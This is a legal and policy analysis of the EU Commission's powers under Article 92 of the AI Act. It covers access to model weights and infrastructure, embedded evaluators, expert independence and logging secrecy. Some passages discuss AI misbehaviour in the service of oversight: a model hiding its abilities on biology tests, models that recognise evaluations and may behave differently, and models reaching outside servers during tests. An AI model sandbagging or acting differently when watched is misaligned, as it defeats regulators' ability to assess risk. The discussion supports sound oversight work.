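Some of these gaps matter less than they appear to in the table, because the Commission can send written questions under Article 91. But the phrase "technical means and tools" would be hard to read as including a power to enter offices. In *Hoechst* (1989), a case about a competition inspection at a German chemicals company, the Court of Justice required public authorities to have a legal basis for intervening in a company's private activities. The EU's other laws on technology companies provide that basis in detail, including what officials may do inside a company's offices.

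An Article 92 evaluation could take place at the provider's offices. If the Commission asks to examine the weights, a provider may prefer to have testers work in a supervised room rather than let a copy leave the building. The testers would then enter with the provider's consent. If the provider refused them entry, it might be failing to give access and could be fined, but Article 92 does not provide for officials to force their way in or call the police.

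### How the list holds up item by item

Model weights have the best legal basis of the items Article 92(3) does not mention, because they are part of the model, and the Act gives access to the model. The regulation refers to "access to model weights" but does not require the provider to deliver a copy. A court worried about theft could therefore uphold access to the weights and still find that demanding a copy went too far.

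BSA objected separately to the power to "modify the system state". It argued that Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate but not to intervene, and that officials might alter a model while customers were using it. The final wording refers to changes "during interaction with the model", which fits an evaluator who changes the model's internal numbers in a test session and records the effect. Such an experiment is a normal part of an evaluation. Ordering changes to the service that customers use would be different, because Article 93 covers corrective measures and sets its own conditions for them.

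Access to hosting infrastructure is harder to justify, since servers are not part of a model. They may still be a technical means of reaching the model, and an evaluator may need to see them to confirm which version customers receive. But the access duty in Article 92 binds the provider and its representative, and many providers rent servers from cloud companies. BSA noted that an openly released model may run in thousands of places that its developer does not control. It asked the Commission to limit this access to infrastructure the provider owns or controls and to add a separate procedure for approaching other hosts. The final text contains neither change. The Commission can probably require a provider to give access to its own account on rented servers, but it can't use Article 92 to give orders to the cloud company.

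Employee-level access raises the most doubt because what it includes depends on the company. For an engineer, it may include a model's weights and test versions, which fit Article 92(3). It may also include internal messages, plans for unrelated products and conversations with colleagues, which are not technical means of accessing the model under evaluation.

A court would probably not strike out the whole list over this, because EU courts try to read an implementing act consistently with the law behind it. It could read employee-level access as covering only technical access to the model and leave the rest in place. The list also gives the Commission little new power, because the Commission can request weights only if Article 92(3) covers them, with or without the list. Uuk welcomed the list because it would provide legal certainty and reduce the risk of long court battles over access. The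 list does help providers know what to expect, but they can still challenge in court whether the Act supports a request for a listed item.

### Limits on a particular request

Even if every item on the list is lawful in general, the Commission can't ask for all of them every time. Under the regulation, the access "shall be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Article 92(4) requires the Commission to state the purpose of its request and the reasons for it. EU law also requires the request to be proportionate, which means it must be able to achieve its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to that aim.

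Suppose the Commission believes that a model deliberately underperforms on biology tests. Testing through an ordinary API would not settle the question, because a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it. The Commission could ask for an API that lets its testers train the model further. If the testers then needed tools that the API did not offer, it could ask to work with the weights on the provider's own computers. To demand a copy of the weights for the AI Office, it would have to explain why access on the provider's computers was not enough, perhaps because it had evidence that the provider had interfered with earlier tests.

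The purpose of an evaluation limits which parts of a company the Commission may examine and how closely. Doubts about a model's biology test results would not justify reading the provider's billing code. A suspicion that the provider's servers send known testers to a safer version of the model might justify access to the hosting infrastructure without access to the weights.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to prefer APIs and treat other means as exceptional. It relied on the word "further" in Article 92(3). That word more naturally means "additional", and the General Court rejected a similar argument in the TikTok case. The Commission could use figures reported by the platform, figures it had requested "or any other information available", and the court found that these were alternatives with no order of priority. The Commission therefore does not have to try an API before using other means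 under Article 92(3). Proportionality will still often favour an API, since it is usually the least intrusive option.

The word "appropriate" is weaker than the wording critics had asked for. PPC Land (2026), a news site on online marketing, reports that AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The difference would matter little in court, where the principle of proportionality applies whether or not the regulation repeats it. The European Commission also used "necessary" in another paragraph, which requires the provider to open all elements of the model that are necessary for the purposes in Article 92(1). According to CCIA Europe, Article 78(2) of the Act already limits the AI Office to data that is "strictly necessary".

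The reasons stated in the decision are probably the provider's best protection. If the only reason were "investigating systemic risk", neither the provider nor a court could tell whether the Commission needed access to the weights. The Commission would at least have to name the risk and explain what it could not find out by less intrusive means. It may not know this at the start, because testing often leads to new questions. It could begin with limited access and adopt a second decision later, which would be slower than requesting everything at once but easier to defend.

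### From the March draft to the final text

The consultation on the draft changed the wording of the access provisions more than their scope. The table compares the two versions, taking the draft's wording from the quotations in PPC Land and the trade associations' comments.

| Subject | Draft of 12 March 2026 | Final text of 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision must specify | Technical means, components and conditions | The same, plus tools and a time limit |
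| Link to the purpose of the evaluation | None, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the objectives |
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Included | Included |
| System state | "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" |
| Employee-level access | "all levels of access granted to employees" | The same, but access "is not limited to" these levels |
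| Records of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to "disable" logging |
| Live data through an API | Commission defines method and duration | The same, but it may first invite the provider to suggest other methods |

The industry bodies got the link to the purpose, the time limit and a possible say in how they transmit live data. They failed to remove weights, employee-level access or the word "modify". BSA had argued that holding the weights gives an evaluator far more than an assessment requires, including the ability to adapt the model for other uses. It also warned that if the EU compelled access, governments with weaker security or a strained rule of law might demand the same.

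BSA's preferred alternatives were API access with a record of every query, tests designed jointly with the provider, and secure computing environments that leave the weights with the developer. It noted that the Code of Practice accepts outside evaluation through an API, on the provider's premises or on secure hardware. Under the Code, however, the provider arranges tests of its own model. The Commission may need to find out whether those arrangements concealed something, so it has a reason to keep options that the Code leaves out.

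On employee-level access, the Commission moved away from what its critics wanted. AI & Partners had complained that the standard was inconsistent because it depended on the provider. A company that let many engineers handle its model weights would have to give the Commission more access than one that restricted them to a few people. The Commission added that access "is not limited to" employees' levels, so a provider's strict internal rules do not cap the Commission's access. This wording makes the standard less dependent on the provider, but it also widens the Commission's power.

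BSA also asked the Commission to make the structured dialogue compulsory before any request for access. Article 92(7) provides only that the AI Office "may" hold one, and the final text leaves it optional. Making it compulsory would itself have come close to changing the Act, which BSA accused the Commission of doing with the access list. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) was more cautious, welcoming the draft as well structured and keeping its comments narrow because an implementing act leaves limited room for changes of substance.

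Uuk had wanted an explicit right to test a model with and without its safeguards, but the Commission left that out too. The Commission probably doesn't need this right if the provider already has a version without safeguards, since that version is an element of the same model. If no such version exists, a request for one is more doubtful, because Article 92 gives access to a model and does not clearly require the provider to train a new variant. The Commission could then ask for the means to remove the safeguards itself.

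### Embedded evaluation

Embedded evaluation tests the limits of the Act more than any other kind of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The call defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period so they can assess systemic risks.

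Such evaluators could notice things that no test of a finished model would reveal. The call mentions models that a company uses only internally, logs of that use, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. An evaluator with this access could learn of a near miss in the week it happened and see whether the company changed anything afterwards.

The AI Office has not yet decided how this should work. It asks whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, how evaluators could widen their inquiry during an evaluation, and who would settle disputes about its scope. It also asks on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and how the report could indicate that the missing material affects its conclusions. Several of these questions make most sense for an evaluation that the provider has agreed to host, because a provider would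 not ordinarily negotiate the scope of an evaluation that the Commission ordered under Article 92.

As examples of the idea, the call cites a white paper on embedded assessments by GovAI, an AI policy research institute, and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate models. To show what a proposal could cover, it points applicants to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* and the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The AI Office is therefore starting largely from what evaluators and policy researchers think is needed. The evaluators would benefit if embedded work became standard practice, so the Office has reason to hear from the providers too, as it plans to do.

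Hungary has proposed that the EU place its own safety teams inside leading AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). This would go further than the AI Office's call, under which the evaluators are independent experts. Company staff might speak less freely in front of EU officials, who would answer to a regulator that can impose fines, than in front of a nonprofit.

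So far, companies that host embedded evaluators have done so voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given employee-like access to six METR staff. It compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside a bank for long periods. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

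OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

A developer with even a limited right to redact can remove a lot of evidence. METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and a regulator might have withheld the same passages from the public. But under Article 92 the Commission itself would have seen the evidence, and the provider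 could not have redacted it.

Embedded evaluators also differ from bank examiners in who controls their access. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't make them leave. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and committed to embedded evaluators only a few days later. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but as she argues, this arrangement relies on the company's good faith and commercial judgment for work that regulators ought to do.

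### Whether the Commission could order a lasting presence

A case for compulsory embedded evaluation would begin with the reference to employees' access in the European Commission's regulation. The regulation also covers live or nearly live information that a provider shares through an API, and lets the Commission decide how long the sharing lasts. Neither the regulation nor Article 92 sets a maximum length for an evaluation. The Commission could argue that a short test would miss a risk that develops slowly, or one that appears only when thousands of agents work together for months.

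Article 92 supports a long evaluation but not a permanent one. It covers evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the Commission must give a purpose and reasons for each request for access. Embedded evaluators would monitor a whole company, including models it has not released and may never release, many of which are probably outside the Act. A purpose such as "keeping an eye on the provider" has no clear end point, and the Commission would struggle to explain which access was necessary for it.

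Access to staff is another obstacle. Under the European Commission's official text of Article 92, a company's legal representatives must provide the access, but engineers have no duty to meet evaluators or answer their questions. The Commission can put written questions to the company under Article 91, but this is a poor substitute for asking an engineer what an unexpected line in a log means. The powers in Article 75a expressly cover staff and premises, but they apply to AI systems and to premises in the EU, while much of the work on the leading American models takes place in California.

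The Commission might look for a broader basis for access in Article 89, which lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply. The DSA contains similar words but also mentions orders for access to databases and algorithms, which Article 89 does not. If monitoring already included compulsory access to models at any time, the conditions in Article 92 would have little purpose.

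The Commission also could not easily create a permanent presence by ordering one evaluation after another. It would have to consult the Board about each evaluation and give fresh reasons for each request. Separate evaluations of three new models could be justified even in close succession. But if the reasons hardly changed and the same team never left, a court could treat the series as a standing inspection, which the Act does not provide for.

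Within these limits, the Commission could come fairly close to embedded evaluation. It could order employee-level technical access to one model for several months, with evaluators working remotely, and also send the provider written questions. It would have to state a systemic risk that justifies this length and set a date or event that ends the access. The Commission would need the provider's agreement or an amendment to the Act to keep a team in the provider's offices that talks freely to staff and moves between projects.

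That agreement could become binding. Under Article 93(3), a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. A provider under pressure might include an offer to host evaluators for two years. It could later argue that watching for a risk is not the same as reducing it, but it would be in a weak position to do so after making the offer itself.

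## Who may carry out an evaluation for the Commission

The Commission decides who tests the model in an Article 92 evaluation. It can use AI Office staff or appoint independent experts under Article 92(2) to do the work on its behalf. Providers can separately choose external evaluators to test their models, but these evaluators work for the providers and help them meet their duties under Article 55.

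An organisation can move between these roles. METR is an external evaluator when it tests OpenAI's models under its agreement with the company. If the Commission appointed METR to evaluate one of those models, METR would become an independent expert and report to the Commission. Before appointing METR, the Commission would have to consider whether the agreement with OpenAI compromised METR's independence.

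*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Office was also recruiting contract staff until 8 September, according to a European Commission notice (2026). A unit of that size would struggle to cover biology, cyberattacks and manipulation for every leading model, so the choice of outside experts is important.

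### The criteria for independent experts

Under Article 92(2), independent experts must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) sets for the scientific panel. Each expert must have particular scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

"Any provider" covers far more than the company whose model is under test. A researcher who works part-time at Google and has no link to OpenAI would have trouble meeting the criterion even if the Commission wanted her to test an OpenAI model. The reference to AI systems widens the criterion further, because thousands of firms sell software that counts as an AI system. Read literally, it could exclude a professor who advises a start-up that makes scheduling software for hospitals.

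Article 3(1) of the Implementing Regulation lists what the Commission must take into account when it judges independence:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, presumably with a provider, though the text leaves this out;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one whose model is under test, going back at least 12 months from the evaluation.

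None of these factors automatically excludes anyone. The Commission could appoint an expert who had advised a provider a few months earlier if it concluded that he was independent. If it concluded that he was not, it could not appoint him, even if he was the best person available. Article 3(1) lets the Commission judge the evidence, but Article 68(2) requires the expert to be independent.

The Commission has to look at contracts from at least the past 12 months. It may look further back, which would make sense for a consultant who worked for a provider for five years and stopped 13 months ago.

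It is harder to see why the list includes earlier appointments by the Commission, and the regulation does not explain it. They might count in an expert's favour, since the Commission has already checked him, or against him if he had evaluated the same provider several times and grown close to its staff. An expert who earns most of his living from the Commission could also be reluctant to disappoint it, but Article 3(1) concerns independence from providers, so this worry fits better under the requirement of objectivity.

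Every appointed expert must make a declaration of interest, protect the provider's secrets and stay independent throughout the appointment. The references to ownership and management indicate that an expert can be an organisation as well as a person.

### How the Commission selects experts

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to choose experts. The ordinary one is a call for expressions of interest, in which the Commission publishes its selection criteria and experts apply. The Commission may also use the call to build a standing list and later appoint people from it without another selection procedure. This would be most useful after a serious incident, when a new call could take longer than the testing. The Commission would still have to check an expert's independence at the time of each evaluation, because someone who had no ties to providers when they joined the list may have formed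 some since.

The Commission may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. They have already been selected under the criteria in Article 68(2) and are available now. The European Commission's (2025) call for panel members specified that they serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. A panel member therefore brings their own expertise, but not the colleagues and equipment of their institute. This may be enough to design an evaluation or interpret its results. For several weeks of testing with large numbers of agents, the Commission would probably have to appoint several members or use its own staff as well.

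The call also created a reserve list of people who met the criteria but did not get a place on the panel. The shortcut in Article 4 covers only panel members, so the Commission would have to use another route to appoint someone from the reserve list.

A provider might object if a panel member who had drafted a qualified alert about its model was then appointed to evaluate that model. The member could be independent of all providers and still have a stake in proving the alert right. Article 4 does not forbid the appointment, but the Commission could avoid the objection by choosing a member who had not worked on the alert.

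The third route is public procurement under the EU's Financial Regulation, in which organisations bid for a contract. It suits large jobs that need a team, software and computing power. The Commission had awarded such contracts before it adopted the Implementing Regulation.

### The 2025 tender for technical assistance

The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, invited bids for help with monitoring providers and assessing the risks of their models, and referred to Articles 89, 92 and 93. It had a value of €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and six lots, which are parts that different bidders can win. Five of them each cover one kind of risk:

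- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN);
- cyber offence;
- loss of control over AI;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use models.

The sixth lot covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models as agents.

In the five risk lots, contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and the threshold at which a model becomes worrying. They then build tests that stay private to the Commission. Secrecy helps because the answers to a public test may be in a model's training data, and a provider can prepare a model for questions it knows in advance. The contractors also fit existing public tests into the same framework, write a standard procedure for reporting results, and brief the Office on new models and incidents.

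The contracts also cover complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming (adversarial testing) and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. The tasks vary by lot.

Contractors have announced work on at least three of the five risks.

| Risk | Lead contractor | Others involved | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety | SecureBio and SaferAI as partners; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors | Announced in February 2026, for three years |
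| Sociotechnical | Technopolis Group, a consultancy | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford | January 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Cyber offence | Capgemini, a technology services company | Wavestone, a consultancy, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory | Announced in November 2026 |

FAR.AI leads the consortium on CBRN risk, which is Lot 1 of the tender, and promises to assess frontier models (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). It is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on harmful manipulation. Technopolis Group describes work, including evaluations as required, that closely matches the sociotechnical lot. Capgemini (2026) announced its selection on 5 November. As leader of its consortium, it will model new risks, develop tests and carry out technical assessments on demand (Woollacott, 2026), which matches the cyber lot.

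Winning one of these contracts does not automatically make an organisation an independent expert under Article 92(2). If FAR.AI writes a set of biology questions and AI Office staff put them to a model, the staff carry out the evaluation. If FAR.AI itself tests the model on the Commission's behalf in an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission has to appoint it as an independent expert. Article 4 allows this after a procurement procedure, but the Commission would have to apply the independence rules first. A check made when it awarded the contract would not be enough, because the independence rules cover the 12 months before the evaluation.

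This could matter for technology consultancies, which often help clients choose and install AI products, sometimes in partnership with the companies that make the models. If Capgemini had such a partnership with the provider whose model was being evaluated, the Commission would have to take into account both that partnership and any contracts Capgemini had with the provider's competitors.

The Act does not make audits mandatory before powerful models are deployed in the EU, and a service contract cannot change that. The headline summary of Woollacott's report nevertheless suggests that the cyber programme could lead to mandatory audits. The contractors may well develop tests that would be useful for such audits.

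### How a provider can object

Article 3(5) of the Implementing Regulation allows a provider to send the Commission reasoned observations if it thinks an expert appointed to evaluate its model does not meet the criteria. The provider can question the expert's competence as well as their independence. For example, it could point out that an expert in image recognition has never tested a language model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

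The provider cannot veto the choice of expert. Its observations do not suspend the evaluation, and the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to answer them. The regulation also does not expressly require the Commission to tell the provider who the expert is. Without knowing this, the provider could make little use of its right to submit observations, so the Commission should probably name the expert by the start of the evaluation.

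The Commission may end an expert's appointment on three grounds. The first is a material change in circumstances, such as a new job with a provider, that puts the expert's independence in serious doubt. The second is a failure to maintain adequate protection for confidential information. The third is that a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

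This last ground, in Article 3(6)(c), mistakenly refers to observations submitted under paragraph 4, which applies the Act's data protection and security rules to experts and does not mention observations. Providers submit observations under paragraph 5. A court would almost certainly read the reference as meaning paragraph 5, since the ground would otherwise never apply.

A more serious gap concerns conflicts of interest that predate an expert's appointment. Suppose a newspaper discovers that an expert was secretly advising the provider before his appointment and still is. His circumstances have not changed since he was appointed, so the first ground does not fit well. The last ground requires observations from a provider, and the provider paying him is unlikely to send any.

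The Commission would not have to keep an expert who concealed a conflict of interest, because Article 92(2) requires experts to meet the criteria and EU authorities can generally withdraw their own unlawful decisions within a reasonable time. Listing a concealed conflict among the grounds for removal would still have been simpler.

The right to object has the same weakness. Only the provider whose model is under evaluation can object, and it has good reason to object to an expert with ties to a competitor but little reason to object to one with ties to itself. Competitors and civil society groups can write to the Commission, but Article 3 gives them no formal role. The Commission therefore has to detect most bias in the provider's favour without help from the objection procedure.

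### The comparison with medicines and food

In a response written by Uuk, the Future of Life Institute criticised the independence rules in the March draft as weaker than those of EU bodies that assess products for public health, such as the European Medicines Agency and the European Food Safety Authority. The medicines agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and strategic advice, even without a contract or payment, and can extend to lectures that companies organise. The food authority requires experts to declare their interests over five years, including investments, research funding and intellectual property. Both bodies publish their experts' declarations of interests.

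The three periods serve different purposes, so the gap between one year and five is less significant than it looks. The food authority's five-year period determines what an expert must declare, and a declared interest does not necessarily exclude the expert. The medicines agency's three-year period restricts who can serve. The Commission must examine contracts for a period of at least 12 months. Which kinds of ties count is probably more important. The food authority requires experts to declare a company's research grant, whereas Article 3(1) does not mention research funding.

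The main argument for looser rules is that few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, whereas pharmaceutical regulators can draw on a much larger profession. Many model evaluators learned their skills at the companies that build the models, or by testing models under agreements with those companies. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI. An automatic ban on evaluators with recent contracts would prevent the Commission from using any of these four to evaluate OpenAI's models. If the ban covered ties to any provider, the Commission couldn't use them to evaluate other companies' models either.

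Uuk accepts this argument and calls experience at a provider a potential asset. His proposal would have been more lenient than the Commission's rules in one respect for the first two years, because past ties to providers would not have restricted who could become an evaluator until 2 August 2028. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would have automatically excluded an expert. Ties from the two years before those 12 months would have counted only if they were to the provider under evaluation, and they would not necessarily have excluded the expert.

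His stricter demands were to ban current ties throughout an appointment and to bar experts from working for a provider for 12 months afterwards. The 12-month bar was meant to stop experts from writing a favourable report in the hope of a job. The final text adopted some of his requests.

| Request from the Future of Life Institute | Final text |
|---|---|
| Compulsory declarations of interest | Included |
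| Public declarations covering three years | Article 3 requires neither publication nor a three-year period |
| No ties to providers during the appointment | Experts must remain independent, but no specific ties are banned |
| Coverage of research funding, computing access and advisory boards | Not mentioned by name |
| Removal of experts who lose their independence | The Commission may remove them but does not have to |
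| A duty to report a new conflict and step aside | Not included |
| A 12-month wait before working for a provider | Not included |
| More lenient treatment of past ties until August 2028 | Not included |
| Clearer requirements for technical experience | Left to the selection criteria in each call |

The declaration of interest is the most useful of these changes, because the Commission cannot weigh ties it does not know about. The final text takes the form of declaration from the scientific panel's rules, which, according to Uuk, also cover close family members. The lack of a waiting period is a greater concern. The companies under test are among the most obvious future employers for evaluators, and an evaluator can favour a company in ways that are hard to prove, for instance by stopping after a few failed attacks.

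Uuk also wanted the Commission to help the profession grow through training, funding for independent evaluators and a public register of those who have worked with the AI Office. The tender provides some money for this and lets contractors gain experience without depending on a provider's goodwill. It is worth just over €9 million across six lots, an average of about €1.5 million each.

### How the AI Office would score external evaluators

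The AI Office's work on external evaluators gives more detail about what it considers a good evaluator. The Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, five days before the Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation. It had selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating models and their thinking on AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part.

The proposed system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On 21 October the Office published its report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. To be qualified, an evaluator should know the relevant field and have the skills to assess systemic risk. An expert on viruses might know which laboratory steps are dangerous but not how to get information about them from a model that refuses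 to provide it, so a biology evaluation would need both kinds of knowledge.

To be independent, an evaluator should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This standard is broader than the list in Article 3(1). A donation can create financial influence without a contract for services. Operational influence could include the provider's control over which version of a model the evaluator tests, or whether the evaluator may continue when the results look bad.

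The participants mostly liked the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. Those scores are difficult to set because a payment of €100,000 might be trivial for a large consultancy, while a small institute might need it to survive. A provider could also influence an institute more through a seat on its board than through such a payment. The Office describes its current views as open to change.

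In its invitation to the workshop, the Commission expressly excluded the requirements for the scientific panel and for the independent experts it appoints itself, so the workshop does not determine whom the Commission may appoint. However, it would be strange for the AI Office to reject an external evaluator as too close to a provider and then appoint an equally close expert for its own evaluation, and a provider or a court could reasonably ask why. The scoring system may therefore influence appointments under Article 92(2) even though it does not apply to them.

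### Evaluators that depend on the provider under test

Suppose a small institute has an annual budget of €2 million. In March, a provider pays it €200,000 to attack a new model's safeguards before release. In September, the Commission wants the institute to evaluate the same model.

The Commission must take the contract into account because it is with the provider concerned and falls within the past 12 months, but the contract does not settle the matter by itself. The Commission could consider that the contract supplied only a tenth of the institute's budget and has ended, and whether the institute expects more work from the provider. But the institute would also be checking its own earlier work, and would have to admit in its report to the Commission any weakness it missed in March. Although Article 3(1) does not list this problem, the problem bears directly on whether the institute can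 work objectively. The Commission should probably look for someone else, and could use its own staff if it found no one.

Uuk's proposal would have ignored an individual expert's finished contract, such as this one, until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest resulting from the contract would have automatically disqualified the expert. The final rules leave the decision to the Commission both before and after that date.

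Suppose the provider paid nothing but gave the institute €400,000 worth of free computing for its research. Uuk regarded the draft's omission of computing access as a gap, and the final text does not mention it either. The text may still cover the arrangement, because free computing usually comes with terms that the recipient accepts, which would make it a contractual relationship. It could also count as sharing the provider's resources. Even if neither description fitted, the Commission could consider the gift under Article 68(2)'s general requirement of actual independence.

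Free computing may compromise the institute's independence more than the payment did. The payment was for a finished job, but the institute may need the computing for next year's research and know that the provider can withdraw it. The Commission would want to know how much of the institute's work depends on the computing and whether the institute could afford to replace it. A small free allowance that every customer receives would hardly matter.

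Testing a model on the provider's servers for an Article 92 evaluation does not make an expert dependent on the provider, as long as the access ends with the evaluation and the expert does not use it for other research. The provider bears the cost, but the law requires it to give this access, and it cannot withdraw it if it dislikes the results.

Research grants can be harder to spot. A provider might fund a professor's university department without having a contract with her. She may not benefit personally, but the grant could pay for her doctoral students. The Commission would have to ask about such funding, because the factors in Article 3(1) refer to the expert's own ties and she might not mention it otherwise.

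The Commission can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the work. An institute with ties to the provider could design a test for use on many companies' models, and AI Office staff could run it and interpret the results. This would keep the institute away from the provider's secrets and from the final judgment. The staff would still need to check the test, since an institute that wanted to protect the provider could leave out the attacks most likely to succeed.

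## Secrecy on both sides: logging, trade secrets and published results

Whoever evaluates a model for the Commission will learn things the provider wants to keep secret. The provider may also learn things the Commission wants to keep from it, because the tests will often run on the provider's servers, which normally record what users do.

### The logging rule

A log is an automatic software record of, for example, which account connected to a model, when it connected, the prompts it sent and the model's replies. Article 2(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that "could track or record the Commission's access" to the model. The Commission may do so only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

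Uuk supports the rule because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. For example, if the provider saw in the first week's log that testers were asking about one family of toxins, it could train the model to refuse those questions. By the third week the model would look safe, although it would still answer questions about a similar family. This could happen without bad faith, because engineers routinely fix weaknesses they find in their logs. The logs would also reveal the private tests that the Commission's contractors are building.

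The Code of Practice contains a narrower version of the same idea. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, bars signatories from undermining external evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. A signatory would therefore find it hard to object if the Commission hid the content of its tests. Article 2(3) goes further because it covers "any logging measures", including those a company keeps for security.

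If somebody steals an evaluator's password and starts copying files, the security log may be the only sign of it. CCIA Europe objected that disabling logs would conflict with providers' duty under Article 55 to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattack. It could also conflict with rules that data protection, cybersecurity or financial authorities enforce. The Commission could hardly fine a provider for a security gap that the Commission itself had ordered, but those other authorities might still penalise the provider.

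BSA also worried that, without logs, a provider cannot check that officials and experts used its source code or weights only for the stated purpose. The Actuarial Association of Europe argued that inspectors normally preserve a record of what they examined, and that the Commission may struggle to justify later measures against the provider if it cannot show which steps it took. The Commission can meet this second objection by keeping its own log. Article 2(3) does not require it to, but without one it would have little to show a court.

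Much of the remaining dispute disappears if the Commission applies "to the extent necessary" to each type of log separately.

| Type of log | What it reveals about the tests | What it does for security |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Almost everything | Can show misuse of the model |
| Files opened | Which subjects interest the testers | Shows whether they stay within their purpose |
| Log-ins and devices | Who is testing, and when | Can expose a stolen account |
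| Amount of data leaving the system | Very little | Can expose someone copying the weights |

The Commission could usually justify disabling the log of prompts and replies, but it would have much more trouble justifying this for the log of outgoing data, which reveals almost nothing about a test and could stop a theft.

### Arrangements that could serve both sides

BSA proposed that the Commission and the provider agree on a logging protocol, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled evaluation environments. Neither worked out the details, but there are several ways to put these proposals into practice.

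An independent body could hold the logs. The provider's software would record the evaluation as usual but encrypt the records so that only this body could read them. The body would warn the provider about signs of theft, and open the rest of the records only if the two sides later disagreed about what had happened. The body might react too slowly, because a thief may need only hours and its staff would have to spot the attack on a system they do not know well. Automatic alarms would help, such as software that alerts the provider whenever an unusual amount of data leaves the system, without revealing what the testers typed.

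The provider could also put a copy of the model on separate machines, let the testers control what happens inside, and monitor only what goes in and out. The Commission would have to confirm that it had received the right version, and test the live service separately.

Secure enclaves, parts of a computer that keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner, could in principle hide the tests from the provider and the weights from the testers. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but not ready for reliable use at scale, because they are still too inefficient for very large computations. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

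Under any of these arrangements, somebody should monitor the model's outgoing connections. The models that reached other companies' servers in summer 2026 did so during tests, and the Commission may want to test a model with its safeguards removed. Turning off the monitoring during such a test would be dangerous, and it is hard to see how it could be "necessary".

### Models that recognise a test

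Even if a test is kept secret from the provider, the model has to process the questions to answer them, and it may recognise that it is being tested. It may then behave better than usual or deliberately do worse.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to have emerged naturally, and turned the answers into a score. Each model's result is the chance that it scores a random test transcript higher than a random real one, and guessing would give 50%. Results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family did best, so models released since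 may do better.

These figures show how well models can recognise a test when asked, but a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Some models do raise the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

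It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The Commission could face the same problem after months of preparation.

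If the Commission keeps its test questions secret from the provider, the provider cannot train the model on them and so teach it, even by accident, to recognise that style of test. The provider could still route the Commission's account to a more cautious version of the model, since that requires only the account name. If the service is open to the public, officials could check for this by sending some of the same prompts from ordinary customer accounts and comparing the replies.

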